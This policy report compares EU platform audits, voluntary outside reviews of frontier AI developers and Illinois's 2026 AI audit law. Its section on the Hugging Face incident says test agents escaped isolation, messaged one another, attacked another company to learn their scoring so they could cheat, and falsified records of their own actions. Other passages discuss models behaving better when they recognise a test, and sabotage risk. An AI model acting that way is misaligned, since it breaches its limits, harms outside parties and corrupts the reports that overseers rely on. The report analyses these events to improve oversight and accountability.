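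The Commission's audit rules may have encouraged this caution. They require auditors to test algorithms only where they have reasonable doubts, although auditors may always do more. The broad duties on systemic risk also had no settled benchmarks, so most auditors checked whether the platform had followed a process. Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that, in the first cycle, at least three of them recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when a new feature needed its own risk assessment. None of the three named a feature that the platform should have assessed before launch.

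### Why auditors skipped duties under investigation

EY gave no opinion on 14 of Facebook's duties in the first audit cycle, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. These duties included the main ones on systemic risk and the protection of minors. The European Contact Group, a group of audit firms that includes EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO, had advised its members that they should often withhold an opinion on a duty the Commission was already investigating.

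The auditors argue that the Commission may hold evidence they have not seen, and that this evidence could later show they were wrong to call a platform compliant. Albert suspects that the auditors also fear legal claims if the Commission contradicts them.

Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly permits auditors to skip such duties. Confidentiality would not justify the omission, because the platform could redact sensitive information from the public version of the audit. EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully, which rules out obstruction as the reason.

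The auditors' argument has some merit when the opinion would be positive, since unseen evidence could overturn it. It is much weaker when the auditor has already found a serious fault, because the Commission's evidence is unlikely to reverse that finding. Under the current practice, the public gets the least information about the conduct that most concerns regulators. An auditor unwilling to give a final opinion could still publish the tests it ran and the results.

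According to KPMG, auditors in 2025 reached no conclusion on the main systemic risk duties for 17 to 18 per cent of the platforms.

### How Meta and Google responded

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says it fixed two faults found in its first audit before the public could read about them (Meta, 2024). In February 2024 it gave users of Facebook Dating a way to refuse recommendations based on their activity. In April it added missing explanations of why it had removed certain advertisements from its public advertising library. Three other findings concerned details missing from its transparency reports, and Meta was still working on those in November 2024.

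The change to Facebook Dating was substantive because it gave users a choice they had not had before. But Meta made it about nine months before announcing the audit results, so publication itself cannot have prompted it. The expectation of publication might have, or the Act's large fines.

Google kept the same auditor, EY, so its audits are useful for comparing years. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2024) on the first audit of YouTube included a statement in which Google's managers listed the duties they thought YouTube had met. PwC's assessment of Facebook's privacy controls had also started from a statement by management.

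In that first cycle, EY recommended that Google Search adopt clearer policies on when to carry out the extra risk assessments that Article 34 requires before a platform launches certain features. A year later, Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) responded to recommendations under Articles 34.1 and 34.2 and six other provisions. EY was therefore still not fully satisfied with risk assessment across Google's services. This does not show that Google ignored the first recommendation, because the new ones could concern a different weakness or service.

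KPMG's 2025 findings include a negative opinion for YouTube on reviewing and removing illegal hate speech, which followed from its opinions on Articles 16.1 and 16.2. These articles require an easy way for people to report illegal content. Google's reply covers 16.1 but not 16.2, so the fault was probably in how easily people could reach or use the reporting tool. EY's 2026 opinion on the same duty should show whether Google fixed it.

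To follow a fault from year to year under the DSA, readers must compare long documents and work out whether two recommendations on the same article describe the same fault. This would be easier if each fault had a permanent number, as GAO's recommendations do in its public database.

### X replaces its auditor

Unlike the other firms, X's first auditor, FTI, judged duties that were the subject of open Commission proceedings. The Commission had opened proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over systemic risks. According to Albert, FTI was the only auditor in the first cycle to give a platform negative opinions on its systemic-risk duties.

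FTI found basic gaps in how X assessed the effects of its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have assessed the data risks separately but did not produce that assessment. FTI also questioned X's policy of leaving more borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X presented this only as a way to reduce risk, but leaving the posts up could also create risk.

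X's *Audit Implementation Report* (2024) responded to FTI's recommendations one by one. The table compares some of X's replies with what BDO, its new auditor, concluded a year later.

| Duty | FTI, 2024 | X's reply | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making its contact point easy for authorities to find (11.2) | Positive with comments | Said it had fixed the fault | Not negative |
| Publishing figures on content moderation (15.1) | Negative | Promised changes by the end of 2024 | Not negative |
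| Dealing with content that may be illegal in several countries (16.3) | Negative | Offered to discuss it with the Commission | Not negative |
| Publishing figures on suspended users (24.1) | Negative | Promised changes by the end of 2024 | Not negative |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (34.2 and 35.1) | Negative | Refused | No opinion |

The better opinions on Articles 15.1 and 24.1 may reflect real improvements, since X had promised specific additions to its transparency reports. The change on Article 16.3 is harder to attribute to improvements at X. FTI objected that when X found a post illegal in one country, it did not check whether the post was also illegal in other EU countries where it was visible, and X did not promise to start checking. BDO may have interpreted the law differently, which would be reasonable, because FTI itself thought its recommendation could conflict with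 other duties.

Even X's fix to the contact page appears incomplete. FTI had asked X to provide the right forms in the languages of all EU member states. The EU has 24 official languages, but X listed pages in seven and wrote that compliance was "immediately observable".

X also used mild opinions as a reason not to act. FTI could not confirm that X judged complaints about high-profile accounts by the same standards as others, so it recommended a check. X replied that more experienced staff reviewed these complaints under the same policies. It refused to change its process, partly because FTI's opinion had been "positive with comments". This shows a weakness in the middle category. Auditors use it when a platform's conduct needs to improve, but the platform can cite the positive label as a reason not to change.

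X cited the Commission's ongoing investigations as a reason to reject audit recommendations on the duties being investigated. It rejected a recommendation on manipulative design because the Commission might interpret the law differently, and Albert reports that it gave similar reasons for rejecting those on systemic risk. Waiting for the Commission was convenient for X because these investigations can take years.

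X then hired BDO. The audit report that X published in 2025 lists 75 requirements. BDO gave no opinion on ten of them because of the Commission's proceedings, and its opinions on the rest were positive or positive with comments. BDO's overall opinion was negative only because of the ten requirements it could not judge.

For 14 of the requirements, BDO examined only the design of X's procedures, because X reported no relevant cases between 24 August 2024 and 30 June 2025. One of these requirements was the duty to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content. It is surprising that a platform of X's size had no such case in ten months. FTI had recommended a documented procedure for these users, and X had promised one by the third quarter of 2025. The audit period ended just as that quarter began, so BDO could not test whether the procedure worked.

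Albert regards the switch as an attempt to escape criticism. The timing supports this view, and so does BDO's membership in the group that had advised auditors to withhold opinions on systemic risk. X could therefore have predicted that the negative opinions would disappear. But the Act allows platforms to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require such changes so that auditors don't become too close to their clients.

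AliExpress was the only other platform to change auditors between the first two cycles. Its first auditor was KPMG, and by 2026 its auditor was FTI, which sharply criticised the platform. A rule against changing auditors to avoid criticism would therefore have to distinguish X's case from one in which the new auditor is tougher.

### What the Commission did about X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It found that X's blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts X had verified and that its public library of advertisements did not work as the law required. Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission drew on X's internal documents and on evidence from civil society groups.

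The Commission opened this case about a year before any platform published an audit, so the audits did not prompt it. FTI's findings may have helped the Commission later, but FTI's most serious criticisms concerned systemic risks, which the fine did not cover and the Commission was still investigating.

Other early enforcement also seems to have come from the Commission's own inquiries. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information to platforms, 15 of which led to investigations. Three of those investigations had ended by January 2026, one with the fine on X and two with binding promises. In one of those two, TikTok withdrew a programme that rewarded people for using its app.

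The Commission did not publish its decision against X. The US House of Representatives published it in January 2026, as part of a campaign against European regulation. When EU DisinfoLab, a group that studies disinformation, asked the Commission why it had not released the decision, it replied that publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. The nuclear industry's reviewers make the same argument for secrecy, but they depend on volunteers, while the Commission can fine a platform that withholds information.

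The fine led to a stricter audit. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising library and give researchers better access to public data. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit of them. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X must carry out all of the auditor's recommendations. Under Article 37, it could have refused them if it gave reasons.

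National regulators, who advise the Commission through the European Board for Digital Services, had considered the proposed audit measures insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The new audit covers only the breaches for which X was fined, so X can still refuse recommendations about systemic risk.

### Repair, enforcement or paperwork

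The published opinions probably led to some repairs, mostly of visible faults that were cheap to fix. Platforms corrected contact pages, added figures to their reports and explained their recommendations more fully, which they could do without losing users or advertising revenue. KPMG found little evidence that platforms' fixes to their systems for handling reports of illegal content would last, and it had no obvious commercial reason to play down improvements by its clients and their competitors.

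It is impossible to tell how much of this was due to publication, because every platform had to publish and there is no group with private audits for comparison. The platforms were also new to the law in 2024 and would have learned to comply better by 2025 in any case. The threat of a fine from the Commission probably mattered more to them than readers' opinions. Few readers will have opened an 86-page report such as BDO's on X, and BDO wrote that only X, the Commission and the national regulator should use it.

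On systemic risk, the audits mainly produced paperwork, because auditors asked for better documentation and platforms could satisfy them by writing it. When an auditor challenged what a platform was doing, the platform could refuse to change it. Pornhub, for example, explained why it would not verify users' ages, received the same negative opinion a year later and refused again. The public could read both sides, as Article 37 intended, but minors could still reach the site.

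These refusals would be more useful if the Commission had to answer them. X argued that FTI might have misread the law, and Pornhub argued that age checks would do more harm than good. The Commission could rule on either claim within months, long before it finished a full investigation. Auditors would then have a standard to apply the following year, and platforms could not keep citing the same uncertainty to justify waiting.

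## Outside assessments that frontier developers have published voluntarily

While the EU requires large platforms to publish their auditors' opinions, developers of frontier AI models have mostly decided for themselves whether to allow outside assessments, what to show the assessors and how much to let them publish. Some of the resulting reports are surprisingly critical, but their contents depend heavily on contracts that the public rarely sees.

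### Where outside findings appear

Outside findings most often appear in system cards, which developers write themselves. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give little detail about their methods. Google DeepMind frequently refers to outside assessments but usually does not name the assessors, so readers cannot ask them for a fuller account.

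Some assessors also publish their own reports, which can include criticism that a developer might leave out of a system card. In early 2026 METR tried another format, a joint report on several developers that drew on their non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR pointed out a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Readers would not have known if a company had left because it disliked the findings, just as they cannot tell why a New York employer has posted no bias audit.

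The quality of reporting varies between developers, and between one developer's own releases. Some analyses suggest that it has declined over time. Each developer negotiates a confidential contract with each assessor that sets what the assessor may examine and publish. Brundage and colleagues accept that some details are too dangerous to publish but doubt that this explains all the gaps in reporting. Several of them know the current contract terms first-hand because they work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, evaluators that would benefit from better terms.

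Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit can support. At AAL-1, the best of current practice, assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues would start every frontier developer at AAL-1 and have the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon.

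### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In February 2026, Anthropic asked METR to review its report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic used "sabotage" to mean actions the model takes on its own that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, such as corrupting safety research or the training data of future models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) states that a small team received the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal critique, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

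METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two main objections to Anthropic's reasoning. The model might recognise that it was being tested and behave better than usual, which would make good test results less reassuring. Anthropic also had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small staff survey. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

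Anthropic made five redactions in the public version. METR read the redacted passages and judged that publishing them would disadvantage Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released part of one passage. Anthropic had said it redacted another to protect intellectual property, but METR thought that passage was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR's review gave readers an outside opinion on whether Anthropic was hiding anything important.

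METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic produced a revised report six days later. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the removed issues was that Anthropic's argument dealt mainly with dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning (training by reward), although earlier stages of training could also produce them. METR published both versions of its review, so readers can see which criticisms it dropped.

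All the issues that METR removed concerned the reasoning or evidence in the report. The updated METR review (2026) kept the two main objections and the recommendation that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of its coding tool, Claude Code, instead of 10 per cent. The two reviews show only that Anthropic improved the report, although six days is too short to expect much change to a monitoring system.

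An earlier pilot offers some evidence that outside review has a practical effect. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage report, and both organisations revised their texts several times. Anthropic said that working with METR "helped accelerate some changes in our practices", according to *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*. This is the company's own account, but a company has little reason to credit an outsider with changes it would have made just as quickly alone.

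### The survey of 16 employees

METR was harsher about the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report in which Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic's main evidence was a survey that asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

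Five of the 16 employees surveyed initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reveals that Anthropic privately told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also saw the survey form, on which the lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50 per cent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 per cent would have given the same answer as one who put it at nearly zero.

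METR found the evidence in the report inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

Anthropic had disclosed the small sample and the follow-up conversations, so an outside critic could have objected to both. The missing answer became public only because Anthropic replied candidly to METR's questions and let METR publish the reply. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes voluntarily accept an embarrassing disclosure, though the error did not change the overall conclusion.

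In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the report, one covering the existing version and the other covering the revision it expected from Anthropic. In the second, METR removed its criticism of the miscount before Anthropic had published the corrected report. METR promised a further review if the public revision changed its opinions. GAO, by contrast, keeps a recommendation open until its staff are satisfied that the agency has acted.

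Anthropic could have blocked publication of either review. But it had let METR disclose that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

Anthropic has not made such reviews routine. Its safety policy promises only to "work towards" public outside review of its risk reports, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so when thezvi (2026) discussed the report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, later began reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

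### The August 2026 reports on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

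Three researchers from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

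OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. Readers therefore had to rely on OpenAI for much of what an accountability audit would normally cover, including whether the company should have seen the attack coming. OpenAI's own report did disclose warning signs from weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

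METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how their test would be scored so that they could cheat. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. The researchers found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records they examined and could not rule out that they had missed others.

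There was far too much material for three people to read, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR caught these agents making mistakes and describing the attackers' conduct too charitably. It did not notice any lies but was not confident that it would have noticed any.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the broad scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the researchers to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in their private report, and removed some context about how the main model was trained. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. According to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, the public still learned more about the agents' reasoning from METR than from OpenAI,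 whose report quoted almost none of it.

OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Any assessor working by invitation is likely to feel similar pressure.

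### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI announced that it would restrict network access during tests, isolate risky projects and monitor its models' reasoning more closely. Staff would receive an alert within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and work would pause automatically if nobody resolved it, according to CyberScoop.

These measures are hard to attribute to METR and Redwood. OpenAI announced them on the day the outside report appeared, so public reaction to that report cannot have caused them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside assessment informed its analysis, but OpenAI had also hired advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help identify improvements. OpenAI would have tightened its controls in any case, because its agents had just broken into another company.

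OpenAI had planned a two-day visit for METR's researchers and initially supplied about 285 records. The researchers pointed out gaps in the data in their private drafts, and OpenAI responded by inviting them back twice and giving them a much fuller set. OpenAI may have preferred to fill the gaps rather than let METR publish a long list of them, though METR also found the staff helpful throughout.

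The separate METR and Redwood review of OpenAI's monitoring system led to more specific repairs. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). The assessors had not verified that the repairs work. If they do, the case suggests that private findings can prompt action, though the prospect of a public summary may have helped.

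ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, citing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A detailed public account of the attack could be useful in such a case, but his office has its own investigative powers, and the attack was already notorious.

### Promises to embed outside evaluators

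On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise. Six days later Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first partner, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the two companies had not yet settled how the arrangement would work.

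Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both developers had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models. It also described three tiers for evaluators.

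| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions, which evaluators can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR's terms are much better than those of its earlier reviews, since Anthropic gave up its veto. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Its access seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. But Anthropic chose which evaluator received these terms, and SecureBio still needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

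OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said they were partly a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord of September. METR will assess alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

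Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. Under the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics objected that this was much less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Employees who know of a problem may be unwilling to raise it if their employer will know they did. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak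 to other employees and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

OpenAI announced the agreements before the assessors had reported. How both companies treat the first seriously damaging finding will show whether they keep their promises, since a developer loses little by giving up a veto over a favourable report.

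### Bargaining power and conflicts of interest

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". For example, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but then got only four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

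The public knows that SecureBio had only four days to test the model because AEF-1 calls for evaluators to disclose their working conditions and conflicts of interest. Readers can therefore treat a reassuring result with more caution. But the disclosure did not get SecureBio any more time. An evaluator that refuses such terms gives up the chance to test the model, and the developer can release it anyway.

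METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models encourage it to stay on good terms with them. It works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff, and some people on one evaluation had close personal relationships with AI company employees. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and employees.

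Accenture's conflict is more straightforward. Anthropic pays for its evaluation work, and Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to companies. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter calling for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture seems not to meet that condition. Anthropic said that money for such work should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

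Personal ties will be harder to avoid than commercial ones. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, pointed out that people with enough expertise will probably have met during their careers. Nuclear reviewers at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) have similar ties, but a public regulator also inspects the plants they review.

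## The Illinois audit law of 2026 and the rules around it

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose which outsiders to give access to and negotiate what those outsiders may publish. Illinois will limit that choice from 2028 under SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act is the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, and it requires the developers to publish the auditors' reports.

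The law has two large gaps. Developers do not have to respond to an auditor's recommendations or carry them out, and the officials who enforce the law have no explicit right to read the full report.

### Which companies need an audit

The Act treats a model as a frontier model if its developer used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train it, including any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up could therefore train one of the most capable models without needing an audit until the year after its revenue passed that threshold.

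From January 2027, large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the Agency) and share the cost of running the Act. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Agency publishes a list of the companies that have filed, so readers will know whose audits to expect. Nobody can know this about New York City employers that use hiring software.

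The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer must hire an auditor every year, but the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. The publication deadline runs from the day the developer receives the report, so a slow audit delays publication.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one. A company could then find and fix faults without having to publish them. This would be an early benefit of the audit requirement, though outsiders would find it hard to measure.

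### What the auditor checks

Section 10 of the Act requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and risks from the developer's own use of its models. These requirements concern "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control.

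The auditor tests compliance with Section 10 only. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor also has to check the commitments in the framework, along with the transparency reports that accompany new models. The audit need not cover the rules on reporting safety incidents and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

The auditor's report must contain:

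1. whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
2. any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
4. the names of the people who worked on the audit, their conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them;
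5. the methods used and the kinds of information reviewed;
6. the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The third item, the assessment of internal controls, may be the most useful. Suppose a framework promises only that the company will monitor its AI agents. A monitoring system with serious weaknesses, like those METR and Redwood found at OpenAI, might still satisfy that promise, so the auditor would report no deviation. The auditor could still criticise the system when assessing internal controls. But DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not define internal controls. A cautious auditor could therefore limit the assessment to who is in charge and whom they report to.

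### Why a vague framework is easier to pass

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, gives "we may also solicit external expert input" as an example of the language some developers use. A developer that writes this complies even if it never consults anyone, while one that promises an outside test before every release breaks its promise if it skips one. Anthropic's existing promise to "work towards" public outside review would be similarly hard to break.

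A developer can also respond to a bad audit by weakening its framework. It must publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification, but it does not need anyone's approval. If the developer had committed to weekly checks and the auditor found monthly ones, it could remove the deviation before the next audit by either checking weekly or changing the commitment to "regular" checks. Publication helps a little, because critics can compare the two versions and ask why the developer weakened its commitment.

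Such a modest test is defensible because an auditor can establish whether a company did what it promised without settling how to measure a model's safety. Experts disagree about how to do that, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. However, a clean report will mean only that the developer kept its promises, and readers will have to judge whether the promises were any good.

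### Independence and access

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. The report must list individual auditors' conflicts of interest, but the Act does not bar people with conflicts from the audit team.

The law doesn't define "financial interest" either. A court might apply the term to commercial ties, such as Accenture's deal to promote Anthropic's products, or might limit it to things like shares and loans. The EU's rule against recent consulting work is clearer.

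The Illinois law also lets developers change auditors every year without explaining why, so a developer could replace an auditor that criticized it, as X did under the EU law.

The access clause is stronger. It entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. METR and Apollo had to negotiate for comparable material. The clause does not mention interviews with staff. The developer may also make auditors read documents on its premises, limit their notes and copies, and bind them to confidentiality. Some of these precautions make sense for a document that explains how to defeat a safeguard, but they also make it harder for an auditor to keep evidence for a conclusion that the developer disputes.

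The Act has no separate penalty for withholding material from the auditor. The state's Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the material does not meet the Act's requirements, but would first have to learn that material had been withheld.

### Who controls the published report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must prominently post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General.

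The developer may write the summary itself, so the summary may be flattering. But readers can compare it with the accompanying report, and the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its framework. A developer can defend such a statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

Redactions are a bigger problem. They must be necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing what it redacted. This is better than allowing unexplained redactions, and "necessary" is a strict standard, but the people one would expect to check whether a redaction meets it cannot do so.

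The Agency and the Attorney General may request access to the auditor's report "with redactions". DLA Piper finds no explicit right for any state body to receive an unredacted copy, whereas regulators receive the full text under the Digital Services Act. A developer could black out a paragraph and label it "cybersecurity". The redaction would be proper if the paragraph described an open route into the company's systems, but much of it probably would not be if the paragraph reported that managers had ignored a warning about that route for six months. The redacted report would look the same to the Attorney General in both cases.

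Another section of the Act exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report held by the Agency or the Attorney General from the state's Freedom of Information Act, along with any of the auditor's notes and work papers that reach them. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some of this material, perhaps during an investigation or a lawsuit. Journalists will not be able to get it from those officials through a records request. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so it should still exist when someone has the power to demand it.

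The auditor knows what the redactions hide but has no right under the Act to object to them in public. Apollo and METR secured that right in their voluntary agreements with developers. An auditor hired under the Illinois law could ask for the same term, but the developer could instead hire a competitor that did not ask for it.

Employees may be the best check on improper redactions. The Act protects staff who work on serious safety incidents when they report a violation to the state, and an amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act protects other employees who disclose a violation in good faith. An employee who had read the full report could therefore tell the Attorney General that the company had redacted a finding merely because it was embarrassing.

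### What happens after publication

The Act does not require the developer to say whether it accepts a recommendation or when it will carry one out, nor does it require the board to discuss the report. English councils must at least hold a meeting about a public interest report, and EU platforms must explain any refusal to follow a recommendation.

The Act requires a developer to respond more fully to some employees' reports than to its auditor's, so the legislators knew how to write a duty to respond. If an employee working on safety incidents reports a danger through the company's anonymous internal channel, the developer must update that person every month on its investigation and on what it has done. It must normally share these reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter.

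Yearly audits provide some follow-up. If a developer is still breaking its framework in the second year, the second audit should report it again. But nobody has to review the previous year's recommendations, and a recommendation can easily be overlooked if the developer changes auditors or rewrites the relevant part of the framework. From 2029 the Agency must report to the governor and legislature every year on safety incidents and suggest changes to the law. It may include audit results if it considers them relevant, but it does not have to count findings or fixes.

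The penalties attach to five failures:

- not publishing or sending a compliant document;
- making a false or misleading statement of the kind the Act forbids;
- not having the audit done;
- not reporting a critical safety incident;
- not complying with the developer's own framework.

The last of these gives publication some force. If an auditor reports that a developer broke its framework, the Attorney General can sue over the breach itself, using the report as a guide to what happened. The law firm Cooley warns clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in the audit process. Companies that fear this use of the reports may try to keep the most candid analysis out of them.

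A developer does not commit a separate violation by ignoring a recommendation or by having a weak safeguard that its framework allows. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, so a victim of an AI accident would need to rely on other law.

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, those are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue. The EU could fine a platform with the same revenue up to $30 million. Paying the Illinois penalty could cost a large developer less than delaying a model by a week, so the law's effect will depend heavily on whether companies care about their reputation or about lawsuits under other laws.

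### How other rules compare

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports, but neither requires an audit. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York first passed an audit requirement similar to the one in Illinois, then dropped it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

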